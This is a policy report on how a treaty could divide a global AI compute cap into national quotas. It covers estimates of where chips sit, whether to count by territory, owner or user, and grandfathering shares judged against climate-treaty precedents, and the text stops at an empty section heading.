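# Allocating national compute quotas among states with unequal AI capacity

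## National compute quotas and today's distribution of AI compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips that companies install in data centres. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Analysts usually measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, converts each chip by dividing its peak operations per second by the H100's. This leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute, the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and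 reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Some researchers and campaigners want states to limit frontier AI by treaty. Their proposals usually regulate compute because chips are physical objects and large clusters of them are hard to hide, whereas an algorithm can be emailed across a border. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, describes one such cluster, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which by December 2025 was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts.

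Analysts can also count chips, up to a point. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains how Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, uses customs records to see where chips go after Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are sent for packaging, the last stage of manufacture. Governments can also withhold chips, because very few companies supply them. Stanford HAI attributes over 60 percent of the world's compute to Nvidia, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States already takes advantage of this concentration. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that, under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need an American licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s.

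Customs records miss smuggled chips, though. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in a report listed on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Customs records are therefore a good start for a treaty's inspectors, but they would leave a large gap in China, the country Washington would most want to check.

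### From a global cap to national quotas

A global compute cap is an agreed upper limit on AI compute for the world as a whole. On its own it tells no government what it may do. For that, states need an allocation rule, a formula that turns the global cap into national compute quotas, where a quota is the part of the cap that one state may hold or use. If C is the cap and s is a state's share of it, the state's quota Q is

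Q = s × C

and the shares of all states add up to one. With a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents, a state with a 5 percent share could hold 1 million.

Nearly all the disagreement is about s, a state's share. Most rules calculate it by dividing something measurable, such as the state's population or the chips it already has, by the world total. A rule can also combine two measures. For instance, s might equal w times the state's share of existing compute plus (1 − w) times its share of world population, and the states would then negotiate over the weight w. They could also drop the formula and list a number for each state.

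The size of the cap also determines whether a state that accepts a smaller share has to switch off chips. A state that has 72 percent of the world's compute and accepts 36 percent of the cap can keep all its chips running if the cap is at least twice the present world stock. Under a lower cap, it has to switch some off. Generous caps therefore make division easier, but only briefly, because at the growth rate in Stanford HAI's figures the world would fill a cap of twice today's stock in about seven months.

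No treaty sets national compute quotas, and most published proposals do not specify how to divide compute among states. This is partly because many of them rely on a training threshold, which limits the size of any single training run. The threshold is the same for every state, so there is nothing to divide. The closest thing to national quotas in practice was a set of caps on chip exports that the United States imposed unilaterally on other countries.

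Allocating compute among states is usually compared to climate negotiation. The limit on emissions is also global, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, and countries came to the talks with very different incomes and histories of emission. No world government could impose a division, so each state had to find its own share acceptable. Diplomats have argued over these shares since the early 1990s, and most of the proposed rules for dividing compute are adapted from theirs. But governments want compute partly for military advantage, and few ever wanted emissions for that reason, so arms control is a better precedent for some of the consequences of a quota.

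### Where the chips are, and who owns them

According to Epoch AI's figures of 27 October 2026, the newest by country, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly series, puts it at 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Recent deliveries also make up much more of the total than old ones, because quarterly additions double about every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the United States goes on taking 78 percent of them, its cumulative share will move well into the seventies, and states negotiating in 2027 would start from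 a more unequal distribution than today's.

Counts of large clusters give a similar American share and a larger Chinese one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States had about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. It also reports a Chinese share of about 40 percent at the start of 2022, although its compilers were unsure whether that figure was real or the result of limited data.

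Everyone else is far behind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union below 5 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025. They estimate that all the major AI data centres Europe has publicly reported appear to contain less computing power combined than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI developer Anthropic. The one figure for India, 1.6 percent, comes from an October 2026 explainer in Hindi by the Indian news site ABP Live. It is plausible but uncertain, since the explainer does not make the number's origin clear.

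These figures count chips by location, and the distribution is different when chips are counted by the nationality of the firms that own them. At the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google had about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies then owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The American companies also run data centres abroad, and Europe has few large cloud providers, so American firms probably own part of the small share of compute located in the EU.

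The distribution of compute by user also differs from its distribution by location or owner. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad. Of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants, roughly 94 percent is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. A count by location would attribute that compute to Malaysia, whoever trains models on it. Whether a treaty should count compute by location, ownership or use is both a legal and a statistical question.

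### Low- and middle-income countries

No good AI-specific compute figures exist for most of the world. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* attributes this to companies treating their chip holdings as trade secrets, governments treating them as security matters, and the lack of a common reporting standard. The report uses proxies instead, which it describes as only indicative.

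One indicator of how compute is distributed among countries is co-location capacity, the data-centre space that operators rent to other firms for their servers. In June 2025 high-income countries had 77 percent of this capacity, upper-middle-income countries (including China) 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries (including India) 5 percent, and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. Another indicator is the TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. High-income countries had 97 percent of the capacity on that list. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1 percent, though they produce 15 percent of world GDP.

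The TOP500 is a poor proxy for AI compute in the countries that have the most of it. It puts the US share of world capacity at about half, compared with three-quarters in AI-specific counts. It puts the combined share of China and India at only about 2 percent, well below any serious estimate for China alone. The list evidently omits many corporate AI clusters. It is more informative about countries with little compute, which have few unlisted clusters.

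Poor countries lack AI chips and, for the most part, have so far not rented computing power from abroad either, though in principle anyone with a good connection can use a data centre in another country. American companies account for an estimated 87 percent of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, about 84 percent of those American exports went to high-income countries, 14 percent to upper-middle-income countries and 2 percent to lower-middle-income countries. The share going to low-income countries rounded to zero.

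### Why estimates of the American lead over China differ

The United States leads China by about 7 to 1 in Epoch's location figures and by 5 to 1 in the cluster counts of early 2025. The five American companies alone own about 14 times as much compute as Chinese companies do. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the ratio for training compute at roughly 16 to 1, according to ServerNews' Russian-language report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. These figures measure different things, so they mostly do not contradict one another.

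Estimates of China's share of AI compute vary partly because they use different units. 何 reports that China has received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent of the compute, since it relies more on weaker chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future, uses Epoch's ownership data to put China's share at around 11 percent in gigawatts, about double its share in H100-equivalents. Older and weaker chips need more power for the same work, so China's share would look larger under a quota measured in megawatts than under one measured in FLOP per second.

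Estimates of China's share of AI compute depend partly on whether they count smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's April estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes both. Two of its writers reached that figure independently, one by adding up chip supplies and the other by working back from what Chinese models need, but they claim accuracy only within an order of magnitude. The estimate equals 16 percent of Stanford HAI's world total, but ChinaTalk thought at the time that more than a third of it was rented abroad. Subtracting a third lowers China's share to about 11 percent, close to Epoch's 10 percent, so the two sources may disagree less about the number of chips than about which country to count them under. The Institute for Progress has since put China at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, also including smuggled chips and foreign cloud access, and a good part of that increase may be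 real growth.

Chinese secrecy, by contrast, tends to make estimates understate China's compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Forecasts have the same problem. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the American share of AI-oriented data-centre power at 67 percent in 2024 and, from publicly disclosed expansion plans, at 73 percent in 2030, with China at only 2.5 of 48.5 gigawatts. That forecast is a poor guide to China's future capacity because Chinese operators disclose much less than American ones.

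The best available figure for a division by location is 7 to 1. It is recent, includes Chinese-made chips, and is based more on trade and production records than on announcements. China's 10 percent share could still be wrong by several percentage points.

### A worked example: 100 units, six parties

Suppose that states agree on a cap of 100 units of compute and that six parties divide it: the United States, China, the European Union, India, the African Union and everyone else. Each unit is one percent of the cap. The parties' starting positions, in rounded shares of the world total, are as follows.

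| Party | AI compute (by location) | Population | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4% | 27% |
| China | 10% | 17% | 17% |
| European Union | 5% | 5% | 18% |
| India | 2% | 18% | 4% |
| African Union | 1% | 19% | 3% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 37% | 31% |
| World | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The estimates in the compute column are most reliable in the top rows. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI. The European figure is rounded up from the "less than 5 percent" given by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the Indian figure from ABP Live's 1.6 percent. The African Union's 1 percent is an assumption, because no direct estimate exists. It is almost certainly generous, since the World Bank found the same share on the TOP500 for all middle-income countries outside China and India combined. "Everyone else" is the remainder, which includes rich countries such as Japan and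 the United Kingdom, the Gulf states, Malaysia with its Chinese tenants, and dozens of states with almost no compute.

The US shares of population and GDP come from the World Bank. The other figures in those two columns are rounded approximations, with GDP at market exchange rates, and are precise enough only for comparing allocation rules. China and India would have larger shares of GDP at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries.

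If the cap were 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the total Stanford HAI counted, one unit would be about 171,000. The US share of compute is 18 times its share of world population, while India and the African Union together have 37 percent of the world's people and 3 units. The European Union's share of compute almost exactly matches its share of population but is less than a third of its share of world GDP. This puts it further below its share of GDP than any other party in the table, including the African Union.

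## What a compute quota would count

In the worked example, a unit is a quantity of chips. Governments could also limit the work that chips do. They would have to decide what to count before bargaining over shares, because a country can be ahead on one measure and behind on another.

### Four possible limits

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, explains that researchers use the word compute to mean either hardware, measured by its speed in FLOP per second, or the total number of operations a task takes. A quota on installed chips limits a country's computing speed, and a quota on yearly use limits the number of operations it can run in a year. Governments could also limit only the compute used to train frontier models each year, or only the size of the largest single training run.

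Suppose country A has 100,000 H100s and uses them 30 percent of the time, while country B has 60,000 and uses them 60 percent of the time. A uses half of that compute for frontier training, split equally among 15 runs. B uses a fifth of its compute for frontier training, all in one run. An H100 running continuously in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, performs about 6 × 10²² FLOP a year.

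| What the quota counts | Country A | Country B | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 60,000 | A |
| Compute used in a year (FLOP) | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | B |
| Compute used for frontier training in a year (FLOP) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | A |
| Largest single run (FLOP) | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | B |

If the two countries divided a cap in proportion to what each already had, A would get 63 percent under a count of chips, 45 percent under yearly use and 68 percent under frontier training. A limit on the largest training run would give neither a share, but it would hurt B first.

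Chips are the easiest of these to inspect. A quota on yearly use would need meters in every data centre, and it would mostly restrict ordinary services. Answering one request takes far less compute than training a model, but answering all the requests to a model with hundreds of millions of users can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it, according to the same article.

A quota on frontier training would not restrict those services, but governments would have to agree on what training includes. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that researchers disagree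 over whether to count post-training and the compute a model uses once in service.

### One training threshold for every state

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest draft treaties built on a training threshold. It would have states prohibit the development, possession and use, civilian or military, of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate those above 10²¹. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), describes 10²⁴ as roughly the size of ChatGPT. Both papers call this limit a "global compute cap", but this report calls it a training threshold because it applies to each system separately and sets no world total.

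*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same ceiling. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission.

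The Miotti draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which, read literally, would exempt training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting either the operations in the developer's own format or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Other proposals set the ceiling much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. MIRI's is the lowest, at 10²⁴. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵, and *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both propose 10²⁷. Miotti co-wrote *A Narrow Path* after the treaty draft, and its ceiling is a thousand times the draft's.

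A threshold leaves no shares to negotiate, but its level still favours some states over others. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s at half their peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, so dozens of countries could train the largest model the treaty allowed. At the same speed, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 32 years on 1,000 chips and nearly four months on 100,000. A threshold of 10²⁷ would preserve most of the gap in model size between leading and lagging states, while a threshold of 10²⁴ would close it for new models.

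Neither ceiling would close the gap in how many models states can train or how many users they can serve. In the worked example, the African Union has one unit of compute, or 171,000 H100-equivalents. If all those chips could work together, they would finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours. The United States, with 72 units, could train 72 times as many models of that size and serve far more users.

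### Who keeps the chips and who gets new ones

The MIRI draft covers chips mainly so that inspectors can enforce the threshold. Its article on chip consolidation gives each state 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres stay where they are. Owners keep their chips, but companies with small clusters may have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. This is close to grandfathering, in which each state's share is proportional to what it already has.

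Owners may also keep running existing models if inspectors can verify what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues put the number of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. Nobody could train another of that size without a special exemption, and states would have no right to use others' models without the owner's agreement. But developers have published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of these models, so lagging states could still run those. Miotti's ban on possession and use would remove the leading states' head start in models, but it would also end services that people already rely on, and it could hardly be enforced against published weights.

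Monitoring would burden some states more than others. A university in Nairobi with 100 H100s would reach the 10²² threshold in a little over a day, and any longer run would need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors. American and Chinese laboratories would face the same rule, but some of the inspectors would come from their own government.

The article on production presumes that sales of new chips between member states will be approved and that sales to outsiders will be denied. The whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must consent to transfers of chip-making equipment. A lagging member state could therefore buy chips, but it could not build a modern chip industry with imported machines unless both powers agreed. The Council may also limit the world's yearly chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow "modest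 expansion for approved applications". Koopmanschap and Barten found production caps in only two of the eight proposals they reviewed.

No article specifies who would get the chips if the Council used this power. Suppose chips last four years and factories only replace worn-out ones. In the worked example, factories would then make 25 units a year. If every owner replaced its own chips, the United States would get 18 of those units and the African Union a quarter of one, and the distribution would never change. If states adopted a different rule for new chips, it would determine the distribution of the whole stock within four years. The MIRI draft leaves this decision to the market, where the richest companies would probably outbid everyone else.

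Scher and colleagues could fairly answer that the distribution of permitted compute matters little to their aim of preventing superintelligence. They also accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement, and they expect nearly all other states to follow Washington and Beijing. But the size of national stocks matters even under a treaty that sets only a threshold, because a cheating owner of 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. The draft therefore allows limits on production, which would give states a quantity to divide.

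### Whose quota a rented data centre uses

A quota has to assign every chip to a country, and a single data centre can involve three. For example, an American company could own a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with a full unit of compute and rent all of it to an Indian company. In the worked example, the Emirates belong to "everyone else", and the totals under each method of attribution would be as follows.

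| Compute attributed by | United States | India | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 72 | 2 | 10 |
| Owner | 73 | 2 | 9 |
| User | 72 | 3 | 9 |

One data centre makes little difference to the United States' total, but counting its compute toward the user's country would raise India's total by half. If India's quota were 2 units, the Indian company could rent the data centre only if India used less compute at home.

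Attributing compute by territory is the simplest method to check, since inspectors already have to visit the site. It would also make spare quota valuable to countries that have few chips of their own. If the Emirates hosted compute for Indian customers, they would use up their own quota and presumably charge for it, which comes close to trading permits. An American company that had run out of quota at home could build in any country with unused quota, so a territorial quota would limit compute in the United States more tightly than it limited American firms' total compute.

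Attributing chips by owner would stop this, but a company could avoid the rule by selling its chips to an Emirati fund and renting them back. Ownership is also hard to establish. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, and that hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

Attribution by user comes closest to what a treaty is meant to control, since the tenant decides what to train. The American licence rule for foreign data centres with Chinese customers already works roughly this way. But tenants can change from hour to hour, and cloud companies would have to tell inspectors who their customers are. The chain of users also has no clear end. If the Indian company used its rented chips to run a chatbot for customers in Kenya, Kenya would have some claim to be the user.

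The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for "any entity within its jurisdiction", which could mean both the Emirates, where the chips are, and the United States, where the owner is based. Its notes on research restrictions discuss a similar case, in which a company in one country employs someone in a second who operates chips in a third. All three states have a duty to stop their part of the activity. This overlap helps a ban because it leaves fewer gaps, but a quota cannot work this way because the same chips would count three times and the national totals would add up to more than the cap. The most practical arrangement is probably to count installed chips by territory and add a separate limit on large foreign tenants.

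### How compute differs from carbon emissions

Some of the arguments for the allocation rules borrowed from climate talks depend on facts about carbon dioxide that do not hold for compute.

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so much of what a factory emitted in 1950 is still in the air, taking up room that other countries now need for their own emissions. By contrast, a training run in 2020 used up nothing that another country could have used in 2026, and chips wear out in a few years. The gains from past compute do accumulate, as models, skills and revenue. The case for giving leading states smaller quotas because of their past use is therefore stronger if it rests on what they have gained than if it rests on harm they have done, unless their models have already made the world more dangerous.

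Unlike emissions, compute also has harmless uses. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a hospital warms the planet as much as a tonne from a yacht, but a chip that analyses medical scans endangers nobody. Poor countries have long argued in climate talks that emissions for basic needs deserve priority. The argument is stronger for compute because a treaty could exempt such uses altogether, and the MIRI draft allows exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The same difference weakens the case for a quota on all compute, which would restrict many harmless uses to stop a few dangerous training runs. A general quota makes most sense if inspectors cannot tell harmless uses from dangerous training. Scher and colleagues think they often could, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could limit chips to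 harmless work.

A treaty against dangerous AI could not leave out lagging states, even if it gave them generous quotas, because according to MIRI, a dangerous AI system built in any one country endangers everyone. Climate negotiators could excuse small emitters from binding limits because a country with few factories warms the world only very slightly if it ignores its quota.

Because compute has military value, a state's position relative to its rivals also matters more than it does with emissions. This does not weaken arguments from need, because the compute a country needs for its hospitals and schools does not depend on what its rivals have. Arguments for equal shares are harder to make, because a larger share of frontier compute would give a lagging state more power as well as the room to grow that it would get from a larger share of emissions. Leading states are likely to resist that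 shift in power even if the cost is small.

AI compute also grows much faster than emissions. World emissions usually change by a few percent a year at most, so the Kyoto Protocol could use 1990 as the base year for most countries' limits in 2008 to 2012. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, or about 36-fold in three years. At that rate, about 70 percent of the stock is less than a year old, and a base-year inventory would be out of date before states had ratified the treaty. However, owners of AI chips have a much weaker claim to a long transition, because they replace their chips every few years anyway. Countries with coal plants and steelworks can argue that they need decades to adjust because those assets last that long.

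Finally, better algorithms can substitute for compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a slightly slower rate, equivalent to doubling training budgets every nine months. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more capable models every year. Miotti's draft has states review the threshold annually, and MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change it immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would be a security risk. But lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much worse below that size.

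Substitution also means equal quotas would not give states equal capabilities, because a developer with better methods gets more out of the same number of FLOP. The old climate demand that rich countries share technology with poor ones is therefore even more relevant to compute. That demand conflicts with the MIRI draft, which forbids states to publish, teach or fund research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, on the grounds that cheaper training would put dangerous models within reach of more people.

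## Shares based on existing compute (grandfathering)

Under grandfathering, each state gets the same share of the cap as it had of the world's compute in an agreed base year. If k is the state's compute in that year and K is the world's, the state's quota is

Q = C × k / K

With a cap of 100 units and today's distribution as the base, the six parties would get the following quotas.

| Party | Quota (units) | Units per 1% of world population |
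|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 18 |
| China | 10 | 0.6 |
| European Union | 5 | 1 |
| India | 2 | 0.1 |
| African Union | 1 | 0.05 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 0.3 |

Per person, the United States would get about 160 times as much compute as India and 340 times as much as the African Union. Raising or lowering the cap would change all six parties' quotas by the same percentage. If the cap were half the present world stock, the United States would have to switch off 36 units and the African Union half a unit.

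Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister (2021), in *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water*, use the same formula to divide global environmental limits among countries, and cite simplicity and available data among its advantages. The formula is just as simple for compute, but the data are much worse. China, for example, would have to declare its smuggled chips, perhaps a third of its total, to receive quota for them, and the United States would be unlikely to want to reward smuggling.

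### Kyoto and the European carbon market

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, limited each rich country's emissions for 2008 to 2012 to a percentage of its own emissions in the base year. Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, notes that Iceland got 110 percent of its 1990 level and Australia 108 percent, while most countries had to come down to 92 percent. Because these percentages are close together, a country's limit depended far more on its past emissions than on what its diplomats negotiated. Poorer signatories had no limits.

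The Kyoto Protocol let Russia and Ukraine emit as much as they had in 1990. The Soviet economy collapsed soon after that year, and by 2000 Russian emissions had fallen by more than a third and Ukrainian emissions by more than half. Critics called the resulting surplus of emission rights "hot air", because both countries could sell it to countries that were over their limits, although neither had cut emissions to protect the climate. A compute treaty could create a similar surplus. If it counted chips by territory, Malaysia would get a quota for the data centres in Johor that Chinese companies rent, and would keep it if those companies left.

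The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, applied a similar rule to companies. Governments had to give away at least 95 percent of the permits in the first three years and at least 90 percent in the next five, according to Knight, and they based most of these free permits on past emissions. They relied on forecasts and unverified figures. Inspectors' first results, published in 2006, showed that companies held more permits than they needed, and by 2007 the price of a permit had fallen almost to zero. Compute quotas based on states' own counts of their chips would probably be inflated too.

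### How much past use should count

Knight distinguishes three strengths of grandfathering. In the strong version, only past use affects a state's share. In the weak version, past use only breaks ties. In the moderate version, past use always gives a state some claim, but other considerations, such as poverty, can outweigh it. Kyoto was moderate, since it exempted poor countries and varied the percentages. The formula is the strong version when applied alone to the six parties.

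The political philosopher Simon Caney objects that applying the strong version of grandfathering worldwide would deny poor countries the development they need to meet their citizens' basic needs. Knight agrees and defends only the moderate version. Exempting harmless uses of compute would only partly answer Caney's objection. An exemption for hospitals, for example, would not help a country build an AI industry, and the African Union would still have one unit for that purpose.

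### Acquired rights

Few philosophers defend grandfathering as fair in itself. The best-known defense, *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens, 2011), starts from John Locke's theory of property in land. On this theory, people who fence off and work unowned land come to own it, provided they leave enough and as good for others and do not take more than they can use. When land runs short, the community stops more fencing but respects the existing farms, even though some are larger than others. Bovens applies the same reasoning to the atmosphere. Early factories used its capacity to absorb greenhouse gases when this harmed nobody, so their countries acquired a claim to keep using some of it after it became scarce.

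One objection is that nobody can fence off a piece of the atmosphere. Bovens replies that nobody can fence off fish in a lake either, yet governments can protect established fishers' claims with catch quotas. A more damaging objection is that countries kept increasing their emissions long after passing the safe limit. Bovens accepts that emissions after that point create no rights, and that developed countries owe poorer ones money for them. But he thinks today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then, so some of the old claims survive.

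Bovens does not think those claims should last for ever. He considers it "bordering on moral madness" to fix American and Indian emissions per person at 100 to 1 because that was once the ratio. If a lake becomes crowded, the authorities can reasonably stop issuing boat licences because latecomers lose only a hobby, but countries that could not industrialise would lose far more. He borrows a case from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick in which a drought leaves only one well with water. The owner may not charge whatever he likes if he was merely lucky, so property rights can weaken when circumstances change. Bovens settles on shares that start unequal and steadily converge.

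Knight rejects even this limited claim because people born after the commons closed had no chance to acquire anything, and what they have depends on inheritance, for which they deserve no credit. Meyer and Sanklecha (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, also argue that the Lockean defence fails, but defend grandfathering on other grounds.

Owning a chip gives a company a claim to keep it, or perhaps to compensation for losing it, but does not give the company's country a claim to 72 percent of the chips that a treaty will permit ten years later, when today's chips have worn out. So although companies paid for their chips and plainly own them, Bovens's argument may not suit compute any better than it suits carbon.

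The condition of leaving enough and as good for others is also hard to meet. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes how the United States tightened its rules on chip exports to China in 2022, 2023 and 2024. China's 10 percent share is partly a result of those rules. The United States can hardly claim a larger share because it left enough for others when its own rules restricted what China could buy.

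Bovens's argument also depends on a long period of harmless use before the limit, and little of the compute in use at signing would date from that period. If negotiators decided that the world's compute had become dangerous two years before the treaty, only the chips that existed then would create a claim. With the stock growing 3.3-fold a year, those would be about 9 percent of the chips in use at signing.

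### Investment and disruption

A more practical argument is that companies built data centres when no treaty forbade it, and their customers came to depend on the services. Abrupt cuts would cause losses that matter morally, and larger cuts usually cause larger losses, so states with more compute should get larger quotas.

Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, develops this argument with two equally rich countries that emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their combined emissions to 10. Equal shares would require the high emitter to cut 5 tonnes and the low emitter none. Knight thinks a split of 6 and 4 would probably cause less hardship overall. A poor third country might deserve more than either, but the high emitter would still deserve more than the low emitter. The argument therefore applies best among rich states. It would support giving the United States a larger compute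 quota than Europe, but not a larger one than India.

The argument also supports less than a proportional share. Knight points out that if each lost tonne hurt the high emitter more than the low one, the low emitter ought to make most of the cuts, and the high emitter's share of the total would rise. He finds this implausible because high emitters usually have more waste that they can cut cheaply. A state with 72 units of compute probably does too.

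In the earlier paper, Knight therefore starts from zero and considers who gains most from each additional tonne. Suppose one country has been emitting 6 tonnes and another 3, and they have 7 to divide. Once each has 3, the low emitter can carry on as before, so the seventh tonne is worth more to the high emitter. This step is much weaker for compute, because the field more than triples its hardware every year and a country's present use is a poor guide to what it could do with more. The European Union has 5 units, but it could still have use for a sixth.

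Switching off chips would disrupt the hospitals, firms and others that rely on them, many of them customers outside the United States. This is still a good reason to protect those services for a few years, until the chips need replacing anyway. Data centres and power lines last longer than chips, but their owners can put them to other uses.

### Which states must agree

Some defenders of grandfathering argue that a treaty is urgent and will fail without the largest users, who will refuse any deal that makes them worse off. They do not claim that grandfathering is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* attributes a version of this argument to Eric Posner and David Weisbach. They think a climate treaty would produce enough benefit to leave every signatory at least as well off, but they recognise that powerful states might demand so much that others bear an unfair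 burden.

Bovens compares such concessions to a deal with the Mafia, and Knight compares them to paying protection money. Paying may be the right decision, but that does not make the demand legitimate. The realist argument could give India a reason to sign a treaty with unequal quotas, but it cannot give the United States a moral reason to insist on them.

The argument is also less realistic when applied to compute. China would have to accept a permanent ratio of 7 to 1 in a technology with military uses, and a treaty would fail without China just as it would without the United States. The naval treaties of the 1920s, which fixed ratios between fleets, gave the weaker powers far better terms. A compute treaty could not win over poor countries by exempting them from limits, as Kyoto did. Grandfathering would also cause the United States some harm, since it would freeze an industry that has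 been growing very fast.

### The choice of base year

The Kyoto Protocol's negotiators bargained over the base year and let several formerly communist countries use years before their industries had shrunk, such as 1988 for Poland and the average of 1985 to 1987 for Hungary. With compute quotas, the choice of base year can reverse which of two states gets the larger share.

Suppose country A has 60 units of compute and doubles its stock every year, while country B has 20 units and quadruples its stock every year. They divide a cap of 100 units between them.

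| Base year | A's stock | B's stock | A's quota | B's quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 60 | 20 | 75 | 25 |
| Year 1 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Year 2 | 240 | 320 | 43 | 57 |

Moving the base year one year later lowers A's quota by 15 units, and moving it two years later gives B the larger quota. If these were carbon emissions, growing 1 percent a year in A and 6 percent in B, a two-year delay would only lower A's quota from 75 to 73.

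At present the United States would gain from delaying the base year. If current trends continued, its share would rise from 72 percent to 76 percent after one year and 77 percent after two. The first year of delay alone would add 4 units to its quota, twice India's entire quota. China would presumably want an early base year, such as 2022, when its share may have been as high as 40 percent. Moving the base year by two or three years could therefore shift more compute than any later bargaining over percentages.

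Knight objects that any single base year is arbitrary. A cold country with a warm winter in the base year would get too small an allowance for normal winters. He suggests using average emissions over people's lives. For compute, the result depends on how negotiators calculate the average. If they averaged the stocks of A and B over the three years, each would have 140 units and get half the cap, because the much larger stocks of year 2 dominate the sum. If they averaged the yearly shares instead, A would get 59 units and B 41. The second method gives each year equal weight, which is presumably what people want from an average.

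### The rush to build

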